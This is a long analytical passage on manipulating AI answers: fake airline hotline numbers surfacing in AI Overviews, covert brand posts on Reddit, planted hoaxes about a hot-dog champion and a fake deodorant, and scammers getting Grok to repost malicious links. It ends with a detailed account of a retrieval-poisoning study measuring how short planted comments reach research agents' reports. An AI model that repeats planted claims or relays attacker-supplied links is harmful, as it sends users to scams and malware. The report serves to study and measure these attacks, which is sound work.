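Gizmodo ran a few searches of its own and couldn't get a false number. Perplexity gave no number for Emirates, even when pressed. It replied that the numbers on generic guides conflicted and that many belonged to third-party agencies, and it directed the reporter to the airline's website. Perplexity may have changed its system after Aurascape's report, or its answers may vary from search to search, and a few searches aren't enough to tell which.

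ZeroFox described false travel-company numbers, and a scam number in an AI-written Google result, five months before Aurascape's report. This casts doubt on Aurascape's belief that it had found the first real campaign to manipulate AI systems into recommending scam airline numbers. Aurascape did add evidence from YouTube, Yelp and Perplexity.

In several of Aurascape's tests, AI systems gave an airline's correct contact details but also drew on spam pages that contained scam numbers. Qi Deng, who led the research, argues that it is "only a matter of time" before more of these pages affect the final answers. They might, but these tests also show that a system can retrieve a false number and still choose the real one. Aurascape's announcement doesn't include how many tests produced correct answers and how many produced false ones, so the risk is hard to judge. Anyone measuring the problem should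 record the pages that an AI system retrieves as well as its answers, because the answers alone can conceal how much planted text it is reading.

### The people who called

The Washington Post's *Google’s AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025) describes the experience of the best-documented victim, Alex Rivlin, who runs a real estate company in Las Vegas. In August 2025 he needed a shuttle to a Royal Caribbean cruise ship in Venice. When he couldn't find a phone number in the company's app, he searched Google.

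Rivlin called a number that he says an AI Overview highlighted. The person who answered knew the shuttle prices and pickup points, had plausible explanations for the fees Rivlin questioned, and offered to waive the shuttle charge. Rivlin agreed to pay $768. He became suspicious when he saw an unfamiliar company name on the charge, and two bogus charges appeared on his card the next day. He cancelled the card and got the charges reversed.

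Only Rivlin saw that AI Overview, but a Washington Post reporter and Mike Blumenthal, an analyst at the search research company Near Media, found both Google and ChatGPT giving the same number as the customer service line of other cruise companies, including Disney and Princess. Google said that it had acted on several of the examples, that AI Overviews work well for common customer service searches, and that it was working on "rarer queries like these". OpenAI said that many of the pages ChatGPT had used appeared to be gone, and that its information can take time to update after a site removes abusive content.

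Rivlin was one of several victims who tried the company's own channels first. Marcia Hannon, who called the false Swiss International Air Lines number described in the previous section, had first tried the number on her tickets, which was disconnected. She then spent more than an hour in the airline's online chat, with 47 people ahead of her, and never moved up the queue. ConsumerAffairs' *This simple travel scam cost one traveler $12,000* (2026), which draws on The Wall Street Journal, describes a Lufthansa customer who received a real email about a flight change with a rebooking link that didn't work. He searched Google, called a number from a sponsored advertisement, not an AI answer, and lost more than $12,000.

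Companies make this scam easier when they hide their phone numbers or leave customers waiting. Scammers pick up quickly. EVZ advises callers to be sceptical if they reach a person straight away, because real airline hotlines usually start with a recording and a queue.

In autumn 2026 the Norwegian public broadcaster NRK investigated three Norwegian phone numbers that scammers had passed off as customer service lines for the airlines SAS and Norwegian. Moja Norwegia's *Fake airline hotlines* reports that the phone companies Telenor and Telia had counted more than 5,000 calls to the numbers since September. More than 900 lasted over ten minutes.

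One caller, Carl Petter Benestad, was trying to reach SAS after his flight was cancelled. A man calling himself Edward helped him change his booking. Benestad made three payments during the 37-minute call. Two went to SAS, and the third, 9,906 Norwegian kroner (roughly $1,000), went to the scammers. The Israeli researchers describe similar call centres that offer to do ordinary tasks and charge far more than the official fee. Customers who get the right ticket may never realise they were scammed.

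The Norwegian figures count calls rather than victims. The airlines SAS and Norwegian wouldn't tell NRK how many of their customers had lost money, and phone records don't show where a caller found the number. Dagens PS's *5 000 samtal till falsk SAS-support*, a Swedish account of the investigation, reports that the scammers spread the numbers on fake websites and Instagram so that AI answers would pick them up. Moja Norwegia passes on general advice from EVZ, which thinks such scammers probably pay to appear above the real airlines in search results. The 5,000 calls may include people who found the numbers through AI answers and people who found them through paid search results.

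The phone companies had an advantage over the websites and search engines, because blocking the three numbers made every page that listed them useless to the scammers, including pages that nobody had found. Telia also decided to end its contract with DIDWW, the Irish company that had leased two of the numbers from it, but stressed that the scam didn't prove DIDWW had done anything illegal. The Cyjax campaign used one number on all its pages, so blocking it would have disabled the whole campaign at once. The scammers would then have had to get a new number, edit the pages and wait for search engines to crawl them again.

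In March 2026 a passenger warned on LinkedIn that Google was showing a false phone number for KLM. Up in the Sky's *KLM-passagiers gewaarschuwd voor fraude* (2026) repeated the warning and named Gemini as one possible source. KLM said it was investigating how the number came to appear. Nobody had established whether an AI system was responsible.

### What Seer Interactive measured

Cases like these can't show how often AI systems give wrong numbers. The marketing agency Seer Interactive tried to measure this after a Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had supplied a scam number for the American bank Chase. It put 178 questions, such as "What is Chase Bank's phone number?", to seven AI systems: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity, Meta's assistant, and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews. The systems gave a phone number 91% of the time. Only 64% of those numbers matched each company's own customer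 service pages, and Seer Interactive counted the rest as incorrect.

Many of the numbers in that 36% may be correct, because large companies have separate lines for different countries, products and types of customer, and don't list them all on one page. In Seer's example, an AI Overview gave one number for the hotel group IHG, another AI system gave a different one from a consumer complaints site, and IHG's website listed several more by country. Seer acknowledges that all of them may reach IHG. Its results also depend heavily on the source it compares against. Only 27% of the numbers matched the company's Google Business Profile, the listing shown in Google Search and Maps, probably because those listings often give a head office number.

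A wrong number may be out of date or belong to somebody other than a scammer. Android Authority relays a Reddit user's complaint that an AI Overview was sending one company's customers to an unrelated business, a client of the user. Seer didn't report how many of its mismatched numbers led to scammers, so the 36% isn't a fraud rate.

The figures are also somewhat inconsistent. Seer reports that Gemini was the most accurate system, at 89%, and ChatGPT the least accurate, at 68%. An average can't be lower than the lowest score in it, so the overall figure of 64% must come from a different calculation or a different set of answers. Seer doesn't explain which. The company also sells GEO services, and it recommends that brands improve their own customer service pages, which is the sort of work that marketing agencies do.

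When an answer cited a page, the number appeared on that page 93% of the time, so the AI systems were mostly copying numbers from the web, not inventing them. This is reassuring when the page belongs to the company, but a system that copies accurately will also copy a scammer's number. Nothing in the test suggests that checking the citation would expose the error, since the cited page would usually show the same number.

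### Are the scams aimed at AI or at search engines?

Cyjax's only evidence that the campaign reached an AI system is one Reddit thread. A user complained that Google's AI returned a false number when they searched for a way to contact United Airlines. The same number appeared on the pages.dev sites. The user called it, reached a person immediately and hung up because there was no recording or queue. The matching number makes the story more credible, since the user is unlikely to have come up with it by chance. But the thread is one person's unverified account of one search, and it doesn't show which page the AI system took the number from.

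The features Woodard found on the sites are all useful in ordinary search. Spammers have long filled pages with keywords and linked them to one another to improve their ranking, and the list of related searches imitates a feature of Google's results page. ZeroFox calls the methods it found "classic SEO poisoning" but considers their effect on AI systems an escalation. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* traces a number that later appeared in an AI Overview to nearly identical scams in 2016. Blumenthal told The Washington Post that the techniques now fooling AI systems are 30 years old.

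Scammers could use the question-and-answer format to target either language models or ordinary search engines. Aurascape argues that a scammer in ordinary search tries to appear high in a list, whereas in GEO the aim is to become the one piece of content that the assistant presents as the answer. On this view, the format is a sign that scammers are writing for language models. But Google's results page already displayed answers to questions before AI Overviews existed, and Ovide found scam numbers in one of those panels in 2024. A scammer who wanted to appear there would write much the same text. The FAQPage markup in the Coinbase scam was explicitly for a search engine.

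The scammers evidently made these pages more for software than for human readers, but the pages' appearance doesn't show whether they were targeting AI systems or ordinary search engines. Michelle Couch-Friedman, the ombudsman of The Points Guy, argues that the scammers behind the false Royal Caribbean number hoped nobody would open their PDF, which was obvious spam. The unstyled airline pages would put off many visitors too. Either target would fit this evidence, because an ordinary search snippet can display a phone number without a click, just as an AI answer can.

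Security companies have a commercial reason to emphasise what is new. Moinul Khan, Aurascape's chief executive, said that scammers bought search advertisements or copied login pages a decade ago and now target the systems that write answers. The Lufthansa customer lost his $12,000 through a search advertisement in 2026, so the older method is still in use. WIRED was more cautious when it covered the false numbers in early 2026, saying that nobody yet knew exactly how they got into AI Overviews, according to The Indian Express' *Fake customer care numbers may appear in Google AI Overviews, warns report*.

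Most likely, scammers publish numbers wherever customers might find them, and AI answers have become one more place. Some scammers have probably also begun to adapt their text for AI systems, as the Israeli researchers believe. Better evidence of this would be a campaign whose pages rank poorly in ordinary search but appear often in AI answers, or messages in which scammers discuss what works on a chatbot. Banks could also ask fraud victims exactly where they saw the number and record the replies.

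The false numbers that Ovide found in 2024 had odd fonts and an unrelated website's address beneath them, and the correct numbers were at the very top of the page. The main difference for customers is that an AI answer may show none of these clues.

Lily Ray, a search specialist at the marketing firm Amsive, therefore wants Google to stop showing AI Overviews when people search for a business's phone number. Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* quotes her as saying that Google has more reliable ways to answer, such as Google Maps and the Knowledge Graph, its database of facts about companies, people and places. Blumenthal also wants Google to take these numbers only from information it has vetted. That would exclude pages.dev sites, YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews, but Google would have to protect its business listings better than it did in August 2024, when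 Blumenthal and his collaborators tried to change the phone number on the listing of a laptop repair business he controls. The false number appeared in Google's results on the third attempt, after about 22 minutes.

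## Promotion and false claims planted in forums and social media

A company that wants chatbots to recommend its product needs to plant praise for it, whereas a scammer with a fake airline hotline needs only a phone number and the airline's name. Praise is more convincing when it seems to come from customers, so sellers post where customers talk to one another, especially on Reddit, a site made up of thousands of forums called subreddits, which volunteer moderators run.

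Reddit attracts sellers because AI systems use it heavily. PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You* reports that Google's AI Overviews cited Reddit more than any other site between August 2024 and June 2025. Business deals may be part of the reason. According to PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026), Google agreed in February 2024 to pay for access to Reddit's data, reportedly about $60 million a year, and OpenAI signed its own agreement that May. That July, Reddit changed its robots.txt, which left Google as the only search engine able to show recent Reddit posts. By the end of 2024, one analysis found Reddit in Google's results for 97.5% of product review searches.

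Marketers often call the business of getting into AI answers answer engine optimization (AEO), which in practice means much the same as GEO.

### Peptide companies in r/biohackers

Peptides are short chains of amino acids. Some, such as insulin, are approved and well-studied medicines. Researchers have tested others only in animals, but companies sell them to people who want to build muscle, regrow hair or slow ageing. Buyers usually inject them.

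In late May 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a long-running subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, stopped accepting separate posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy and limited discussion of both to weekly threads. They said companies selling these treatments had been posting in the subreddit to influence AI answers. The news site 404 Media interviewed them for its article *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, published on 3 June.

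The moderators described two ways of doing it. In the simpler one, a brand's account or a paid poster joins a discussion and recommends a product. One moderator didn't much mind this, because companies have always tried to generate word of mouth.

The other method takes more planning. Someone posts a broad question in a supplements forum, such as whether vitamin D deserves the hype. Nearly everyone there has an opinion, so the thread quickly fills with real replies and becomes prominent. Brands then add mentions of their products, which look like the experiences of ordinary users. The moderator said that an agency plans the entire thing. If so, members unknowingly help the campaign, because their replies make the thread popular and surround the advertisement with honest conversation.

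The moderator also believes that agencies study which kinds of thread language models favour and put brand names in "the exact right places". Placement may well matter, because the research agents in the Cornell Tech tests often read only the beginning of a long page. But the moderator can't see an agency's reasons for writing its posts. Threads with hundreds of replies also tend to rank well in ordinary search, so an agency could use this method without knowing anything about language models.

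It is much less clear what ChatGPT and Google told people as a result. PPC Land's account of the investigation doesn't quote any AI answers that recommended a peptide seller, or name any of the sellers. The moderators' testimony is good evidence that companies were posting in disguise, because moderators read the subreddit every day and can compare accounts, but it is weaker evidence that the posts influenced the chatbots' answers. To test that, someone could ask the chatbots a fixed set of questions about peptides, record which Reddit threads they retrieved, and check whether the recommended brands came from suspicious comments.

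The moderators were worried about injuries as well as spam. Teenagers visit the subreddit hoping to grow taller or more muscular, and one moderator accused sellers of using AI manipulation to get them to buy. Checking a seller's reputation elsewhere may not help much. In an August 2026 blog post, *The sloppification of peptides*, subtitled "Nobody in the comments is real", Stanley (2026) described trying to buy from this market, where AI coding tools let anyone make a convincing shop. One supplier that many websites recommended had a polished site, claimed laboratory testing and had good reviews on Trustpilot.

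Moving new discussion into weekly threads also leaves the old threads where they are, and AI systems can continue to retrieve them.

### Accounts, posters and votes

A new account that immediately praises a product looks suspicious, so marketers first "warm up" accounts by posting about unrelated subjects until each account has a believable history. A marketer might post about football and baking for months before using the account to recommend Velorn, the invented contract-cancelling firm from the first section.

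Some campaigns pay real people to post instead. These posts are harder to detect because only the payment is hidden. The account and its history are real, and the poster may even like the product. PPC Land adds that others have set up communities that reward members for posting material that helps a brand.

Agencies advertise such services openly. RedRover, one of the firms in 404 Media's investigation, offers "an army of agents publishing blog content and reddit posts" to improve clients' visibility in search engines and AI answers. An agency's website is poor evidence of whether its service works.

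Votes also help attackers. Reddit users vote comments up or down, and by default the most popular ones usually appear near the top of a thread, where AI systems are more likely to read them. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reports that Reddit removes nearly two million fake votes a day. People fake votes for many reasons, including politics and vanity, so we can't tell from this figure how many were meant to influence chatbots. It also leaves out the fake votes that Reddit missed. The reports on the peptide case describe methods but not prices, so it is hard to say how large the trade in accounts and votes is.

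This business extends beyond Reddit. A Wall Street Journal investigation in January 2026 found companies paying specialists to influence ChatGPT's product recommendations. BGR describes consultants who spread self-serving blog posts across many sites. Products promoted this way include cannabis gummies, hair transplant clinics and retirement accounts that hold gold, according to the BBC.

BGR also cites a December 2025 study by Ahrefs, which sells marketing software. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for recommendations, it relied on blogs and online lists about 67% of the time. Nearly 80% of the more than 1,000 blog posts it cited had been updated that year, and BGR concludes from this that recency mattered more than anything else. The 80% figure alone doesn't support that conclusion, because ChatGPT could have produced the same result by picking posts at random if four out of five posts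 on these subjects had been updated that year.

### A hot-dog champion and an imaginary deodorant

Two people tested how little it takes to get a false claim into an AI answer. Their results help explain when planted text succeeds, although neither of them posted on a forum.

In February 2026, BBC reporter Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal site that ranked technology journalists by their performance in an invented South Dakota hot-dog-eating contest, with himself in first place. The other contestants were a mixture of imaginary people and real journalists who had given him permission. In a Scientific American interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says the idea came from search specialist Lily Ray, who had told him that companies were manipulating AI answers by publishing articles on their own websites.

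Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that within a day, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating Germain's false hot-dog-eating ranking as fact, while Claude was not. Germain also published a page about invented traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. During an interview, the host searched for them on Google, and an AI Overview described them as real.

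These were among the easiest claims to plant. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data showed essentially no searches for the hot-dog topic, so Germain had no competition. Anyone who asked was probably checking whether his trick had worked. Filling a data void doesn't show that he could have displaced an established answer.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to displace Germain's claim with an article that ranked her first in a later contest in Paris, but the AI system still named him as champion. He suspects that the BBC article and several blog posts had by then strengthened his claim, even though the BBC article said it was false. If he is right, reporting on a hoax can make it harder to displace, but one failed attempt does not establish that.

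Deana Burke, a marketer, chose natural deodorant, a product with real competition. She first asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for product recommendations about 8,700 times, according to the marketing company Dataiads. The brand Native appeared in 81% of the answers about natural deodorant. In July 2026 she bought a web address for $11.25 and spent about an hour building a three-page site for Morrowen, a deodorant that doesn't exist. She added one post on Substack, a newsletter service that anyone can join, and then changed nothing for 30 days. She used no fake reviews, and MediaPost's *Phony Deodorant Brand Is Quickly Recommended By AI* (2026) quotes her as saying "I didn't spam Reddit".

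it-daily's *Into ChatGPT’s Product Recommendations with 11 Dollars and an Hour of Work* reports that ChatGPT, with web search on, put Morrowen first in all four answers about skin irritation from ingredients such as baking soda. One of those answers placed it above MAGS Skin, a real brand with clinical tests. With search off, ChatGPT never mentioned Morrowen, which suggests that it found the brand through retrieval and hadn't learned of it in training. Claude and Gemini never named it either. MediaPost says that "other LLMs" also recommended the product, but the two more detailed accounts agree that only ChatGPT did.

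Morrowen also didn't appear in answers to any of 13 broader questions, such as which deodorant is best. Native, the market leader, was still the first brand named in 99 of 180 answers to those questions. Burke succeeded only on narrow questions that few other pages addressed. Her website matched those questions closely because it was about the same ingredients and skin type.

The test produced only four answers to two questions, and Dataiads notes that a user's account history and memory settings can change what ChatGPT recommends. Fractl, another marketing agency, ran a larger test with an invented company. According to ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026), AI models recommended the company in up to 100% of runs, but about half of the suggested brands changed when the researchers asked the same question twice. Because answers vary this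 much, four first places in a row in the smaller test are hard to dismiss as chance, but someone should repeat that test from other accounts. It also can't separate the effect of the website from that of the Substack post.

In October 2026, the American radio programme Marketplace opened a discussion of chatbot manipulation with a researcher who had invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it. The programme's summary doesn't name the brand, but it is almost certainly Morrowen.

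Claude may have done well in both tests because it had not read the false claims, rather than because it is better at recognising them. In a test of another brand invented by Ahrefs, WPPoland's *AI experiment the fake brand Xarumei and LLM hallucinations* reports that Claude never made up facts about the company but also never used anything from its website. A system that doesn't use company websites is safe from a fake brand's site, but it may also overlook a real new company.

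False medical claims are more serious. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by computer screens. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* reports that ChatGPT could suggest it to people who described sore eyes and pink eyelids. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she says she also invented a university and a researcher to make the disease more credible. She designed the hoax with training data in mind, so the answers may have drawn on training as well as retrieval.

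### Links that Grok repeated

The attackers described so far published content and waited for a user to ask a question that would lead an AI system to retrieve it, but scammers on the social network X asked the question themselves.

X doesn't allow links in promoted posts, which advertisers pay to show to more people. In September 2025 Nati Tal, head of the research team at the security company Guardio, described how scammers got around this rule (The Hacker News, *Grok AI to Bypass Ad Protections*, 2025). They promoted a video, usually with adult content as bait, and put a link in the small "From:" field underneath, which X apparently didn't check. Then, in a reply to their own post, they tagged X's AI assistant Grok and asked where the video came from. Grok read the field and posted the link in its public answer.

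People scrolling past could now see a link from X's own assistant that X would have blocked in the advertisement itself. The links led through advertising networks to scams and malware. Some opened fake CAPTCHA pages, which imitate the tests websites use to tell humans from bots, and others led to programs that steal information from a victim's computer.

This attack avoids most of the obstacles that a planted Reddit comment faces. The scammer points the AI system to the post, so the text doesn't have to enter a search index or rank well, and the scammer doesn't have to guess a user's question. The attack also didn't depend on a false claim, since the link really was in the field Grok was asked about. Checking only whether answers are accurate would therefore miss the problem. Grok would have to check whether the link was safe, or X would have to scan the field.

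Guardio told The Hacker News that it had found hundreds of accounts doing this within a few days, each with hundreds or thousands of similar posts. The accounts kept posting until X suspended them. According to Notebookcheck's *Scammers are using X's Grok AI to spread malicious links*, Tal said the promoted posts received between 100,000 and more than five million impressions. An impression means only that X displayed the post, so the figures don't show how many people saw Grok's reply, clicked the link or downloaded anything. Tal also claimed that Grok's replies improved the links' standing with search engines, but the reports include no measurements of this.

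All of these findings come from Guardio. Others could easily have checked the technique at the time, because Grok's replies were public. ForkLog reports that Tal informed X.

Propagandists could use the same platforms. BGR lists mass propaganda as a risk of GEO but gives no example of a government reaching chatbots through social media posts or Wikipedia. Burke's results suggest that such a campaign would have trouble changing answers about a major war, where it would compete with thousands of existing pages, just as Morrowen couldn't displace Native. The campaign might do better with an invented scandal about a minor official, because there may be no other page to contradict the story.

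### Where marketing becomes deception

Marketers have a reasonable case for trying to influence AI answers. Companies have long written web pages for customers to find, and customers increasingly ask a chatbot instead of searching. HubSpot, which sells marketing software, said in April 2026 that visits to its customers' websites from unpaid search results had fallen by 27% in a year. HubSpot launched a tool for tracking AI answers the same month, so it had a reason to publicise the decline, but businesses that depend on search traffic can't ignore a loss of that size.

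Dataiads, which sells product-data services, argues that legitimate GEO is ordinary content marketing that reaches readers in a new way. A company publishes true, documented claims and answers specific questions that nobody else has answered well. This can benefit customers. For example, if a small company makes a deodorant that suits people who react to baking soda, but chatbots recommend Native to nearly everyone, a clear page about the smaller company's product may be the only way those people hear of it. Burke's fake brand had no product, but it succeeded by otherwise doing what an honest newcomer would do.

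Companies can also take part in Reddit discussions openly. In September 2025 Brent Csutoras, a marketing strategist who has used Reddit since 2006, answered questions in a subreddit for businesses about how to do this legitimately. If a Velorn employee posts under the company's name and explains its fee, readers get information they may want and know who is speaking. An employee who poses as a relieved customer, like the account in the first section, hides their connection to the company.

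The harder case is a real customer who likes Velorn and is paid to say so. The praise may be sincere, but readers would probably give it less weight if they knew about the payment, so hiding the payment is also deceptive, though less so than inventing a customer.

The r/biohackers moderator was more lenient, willing to tolerate promotion that resembled ordinary word of mouth and objecting mainly to coordinated campaigns designed to influence language models. The distinction makes sense for keeping a forum usable, since a planned campaign does far more damage than an occasional recommendation. However, it is hard to apply because a comment looks the same whether its author was thinking of chatbots or human readers. A rule requiring posters to disclose their connection to a company would avoid guessing at their intent, though moderators would still have to find out who had been paid.

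Disclosure can fail to reach people who get a company's claims through a chatbot. Germain cites a study which found that when people ask ChatGPT for the best product of some kind, about 44% of the time it cites a list in which a company ranks itself first. Someone who opens such a list on the company's website can see who published it and discount the ranking, but in a chatbot's answer the same ranking can look like independent advice. Burke said that ChatGPT had "laundered" her claims about Morrowen by repeating her own advertising in the voice of a neutral adviser.

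An honest company can mislead people unintentionally if an AI system repeats the company's praise of itself without saying who wrote it. AI companies could reduce this problem by having their systems name the source in the sentence itself, for example "Velorn says its service is the fastest", instead of relying on a link that few users open. This would help with openly published marketing but not with a paid comment on Reddit, which the system would attribute to a customer.

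Google's John Mueller warned in August 2025 that people who urgently push new acronyms such as GEO and AEO are more likely to be "just making spam and scamming". Google has told the BBC that its AI Overviews are "99% spam-free", according to BGR. Even if that is true across all searches, the share of spam could be much higher for questions about peptides or hair transplants, where sellers have the most to gain from planting an answer.

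## How often a planted comment reaches the answer

The invented deodorant and the hot-dog champion show that a planted page can change a chatbot's answer, but each was a single attempt by one person. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech released a study of planted forum comments. They measured how often research agents retrieve pages that anyone can add to, and how often a sentence planted on one of those pages reaches the finished report. They call the attack Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning (WARP).

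In their best-known result, about 13 planted words succeeded in 38 to 51% of the runs in which the agent had already received the planted text, and in 22 to 37% of all runs.

### How much of the agents' reading is UGC

The researchers chose subjects on which people value advice from other customers and manipulation could be profitable. They randomly drew 11 topics, with 176 questions in all, from a catalogue of 4,334 questions. Each topic has one to three basic questions, such as how to cancel Xfinity, the internet service of the American company Comcast, and ten rewordings of each. Other topics include brunch in Detroit, antivirus software, cryptocurrency, and dating apps for divorced men over 50. The researchers didn't intend the set to represent web searches in general.

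They put the questions to the three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, which all got Google search results through the same paid service. They put the same questions to two commercial agents, OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research, which show only the pages they cite. They counted pages on Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora as UGC.

| Agent | Pages retrieved per question | UGC share of retrieved pages | UGC share of citations |
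|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 12.5 | 16.7% | 16.9% |
| STORM | 28.4 | 18.7% | 18.6% |
| OmniThink | 5.9 | 23.4% | 18.9% |
| Gemini Deep Research | not visible | not visible | 12.1% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | not visible | not visible | 0.4% |

OmniThink has the highest share of UGC but reads the fewest pages, so it retrieves only about 1.4 UGC pages per question, compared with 5.3 for STORM. Reddit supplies between 54% and 71% of the UGC pages, depending on the agent, and YouTube supplies nearly a third of OmniThink's. The agents can't watch the videos and read only text such as titles and descriptions, where the airline scammers put their phone numbers.

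The real share of publicly writable pages is probably higher, because the count covers only eight platforms. It leaves out Comcast's customer forum and Yelp, which the sample reports also cite.

*One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026), a study of AI product recommendations, describes user-generated pages as the easiest place to plant text because they benefit from the host site's standing in search.

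Of the two commercial agents, Gemini cited user-generated content (UGC) far more often, in 623 of its 5,157 citations (12%), compared with 3 of 748 (0.4%) for OpenAI's agent. OpenAI's agent may retrieve little UGC, or it may read forum threads but cite other sources. A page can influence a report without being cited, so the 0.4% figure may understate UGC's influence.

### The same few pages

An attacker can't comment everywhere, so what matters is whether the same page keeps coming up. The researchers call this recurrence, and define it as the share of a topic's questions for which an agent retrieves the page:

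recurrence = questions for which the agent retrieves the page ÷ all questions on the topic

One topic consisted of 11 versions of the question of whether a Roomba i3 or a Dyson V15 is the better vacuum cleaner. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11, so its recurrence was 100%. A page retrieved for three of the questions would have a recurrence of 27%.

Most topics had at least one UGC page that came up for two or more questions. Co-STORM retrieved 54 such pages across the 11 topics, OmniThink 40 and STORM 163. The topic of cancelling Xfinity had the most, with 48 in STORM's runs alone. Weight-loss supplements had one for STORM and none for the other two, perhaps because health authorities' websites fill those results. Among the commercial agents, Gemini showed a similar pattern. In its citations, 102 UGC pages recurred, and it cited one YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity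 19 times.

Some of this repetition is expected, because the questions in a topic are mostly rewordings of one another, and a good search engine should return similar pages for them. The repetition is still just as useful to an attacker, since real customers also ask the same thing in different words. But the figures describe only narrow topics. A later test by the same researchers showed that questions about a broad subject, such as supplements, have fewer pages in common.

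A comment aimed at one agent may also reach another, since 37 of Co-STORM's 54 recurring pages also recurred for STORM. But both agents use the same search supplier, and the overlap could be smaller with an agent that uses a different search engine.

### Altering the search results instead of the web

The researchers considered it unethical to post false recommendations where real people might read them, so they built GeoStorm, a program that sits between an agent and its search service. When a search returns the target page, GeoStorm adds the planted text to the end of what the agent receives, leaving the live web unchanged. It does nothing when a search doesn't return the page, so the attack still depends on the agent finding the page.

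Each planted text promoted something that doesn't exist, such as a Mexican restaurant in Austin called Sol Azteca or a service called CancelEase that helps people leave Xfinity. If the name appeared in a report, the planted text was almost certainly the source. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote a promotional passage for each topic, rewrote it following advice on generative engine optimization (GEO), and shortened it to about 13 words.

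For the basic attack, the researchers altered one page per topic, the UGC page that each agent had retrieved most often in earlier, unaltered runs. Access to the agents' search records for the test questions gave their simulated attacker an advantage over a real scammer, who would have to search for likely questions and guess which pages an agent would find. The model that wrote the planted text also saw at least 80% of the test questions. The researchers say that an attacker doesn't need to know how a user will phrase a question. That is plausible given how often pages recur, but the main results don't separate the questions the model saw from those it didn't.

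### From exposure to mention

A planted text can fail because the agent never receives it, or because the agent receives it and leaves it out of the report. Multiplying the two rates gives the overall result. For Co-STORM, with one altered page per topic:

60.6% exposure × 50.6% mention rate given exposure = 30.7% mention rate

In 1,000 runs, the agent would receive the planted text about 606 times and name the invented product in about 307 reports. The same calculation gives the other agents' results, apart from rounding.

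| Agent | Exposure | Mention rate given exposure | Mention rate, all runs | Mention rate, all runs, three altered pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% | 40.9% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% | 45.8% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% | 32.8% |

The headline range of 38 to 51% comes from the second column of figures. The study's abstract gives this range as the share of reports that cited the planted text, but omits the condition that the agent had already retrieved it. *Security of Deep Research Agents*, a survey by Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), repeats the abstract's version. Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy* correctly reports the figure as the mention rate after an agent has retrieved the text. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* quotes the researchers as saying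 that such a snippet can produce spam "pretty consistently", and refers to the agents behind ChatGPT and Google's AI search, although the researchers attacked neither.

An AI company needs the rate given exposure to know how its model treats planted text. Someone judging whether the attack is worth the trouble, or estimating how often users will see the result, needs the rate for all runs.

Altering more pages was the easiest way to raise the overall rate. With three altered pages per topic, STORM's exposure rose to 87.5%. When the researchers altered every result from the most frequently retrieved subreddit or forum section, exposure reached 90.3%, and STORM named the invented product in just over half of all runs. A real attacker would have to post in a great many threads to achieve that.

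More exposure didn't always lead to more mentions. Altering a whole subreddit or section raised OmniThink's exposure to 86.4%, but its mention rate when exposed fell to 23.1%. Its overall mention rate was 20%, slightly lower than with a single altered page.

Mentions range from passing references to firm recommendations. One Co-STORM report mentioned Sol Azteca after several real restaurants but called it "highly recommended". A STORM report said that some Xfinity customers had turned to services like CancelEase, although the only evidence for this was a single planted sentence.

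### Snippets and whole threads

The basic test makes one generous assumption. Whenever the target page came up, GeoStorm added the planted words to its search snippet. On the live web, the search engine decides which 25 or so words of a page to show, and a new comment far down a popular thread may never be among them. A real attack on an agent that reads only snippets therefore has to clear another hurdle:

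mention rate = chance the page comes up × chance the snippet shows the comment × mention rate given exposure

Nobody has measured how often the snippet shows the comment. If it did so one time in four, Co-STORM's overall rate would fall from 30.7% to just under 8%. The researchers describe adding the text at the end as the worst position for the attacker. That is true of a long page, where software may cut off the end, but the model will read all of a 25-word snippet.

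A second test avoids this problem. The researchers took complete Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, from an archive and added about 130 words of promotion to the end of each. They altered three pages per topic. The planted text made up between 0.5% and 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved, but the mention rate given exposure was 52.5% for Co-STORM, 40.6% for STORM and 29.7% for OmniThink.

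The researchers compare these rates with the snippet test on one page and find little difference for Co-STORM. The snippet test on three pages is a fairer comparison, where the rates given exposure were 61.9%, 52.4% and 41.7%. By that comparison, surrounding the promotion with a whole thread lowered its success rate by 9 to 12 percentage points, even though the promotion was ten times as long.

Across all runs, the invented product appeared in 18.8% of Co-STORM's reports, 30.7% of STORM's and 18.3% of OmniThink's. These figures are probably better for judging a system that opens the pages it finds, because they don't depend on which text a search engine puts in a snippet.

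### Length and topic

The researchers tested how much text an attacker needs by trying seven lengths on the questions about cancelling Xfinity. With about eight words, Co-STORM always cited the altered page but named CancelEase in only 15% of exposed runs. With about 21 words, it named the service every time. STORM named it around 90% of the time at both 21 and 35 words, but only 64% at 26 words and 76% at the full 131. OmniThink stayed between 25% and 50% at every length. One ordinary sentence is apparently enough, which helps an attacker who wants the comment to look casual.

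These rates come from so few cases that they can vary a lot by chance, and small differences between topics or lengths are weak evidence of a real effect. With a 13-word text, Co-STORM named CancelEase for 13 of 18 exposed questions (72%) in the length test but for 7 of 17 (41%) in the main test, though both tests used the same topic and method of choosing the page.

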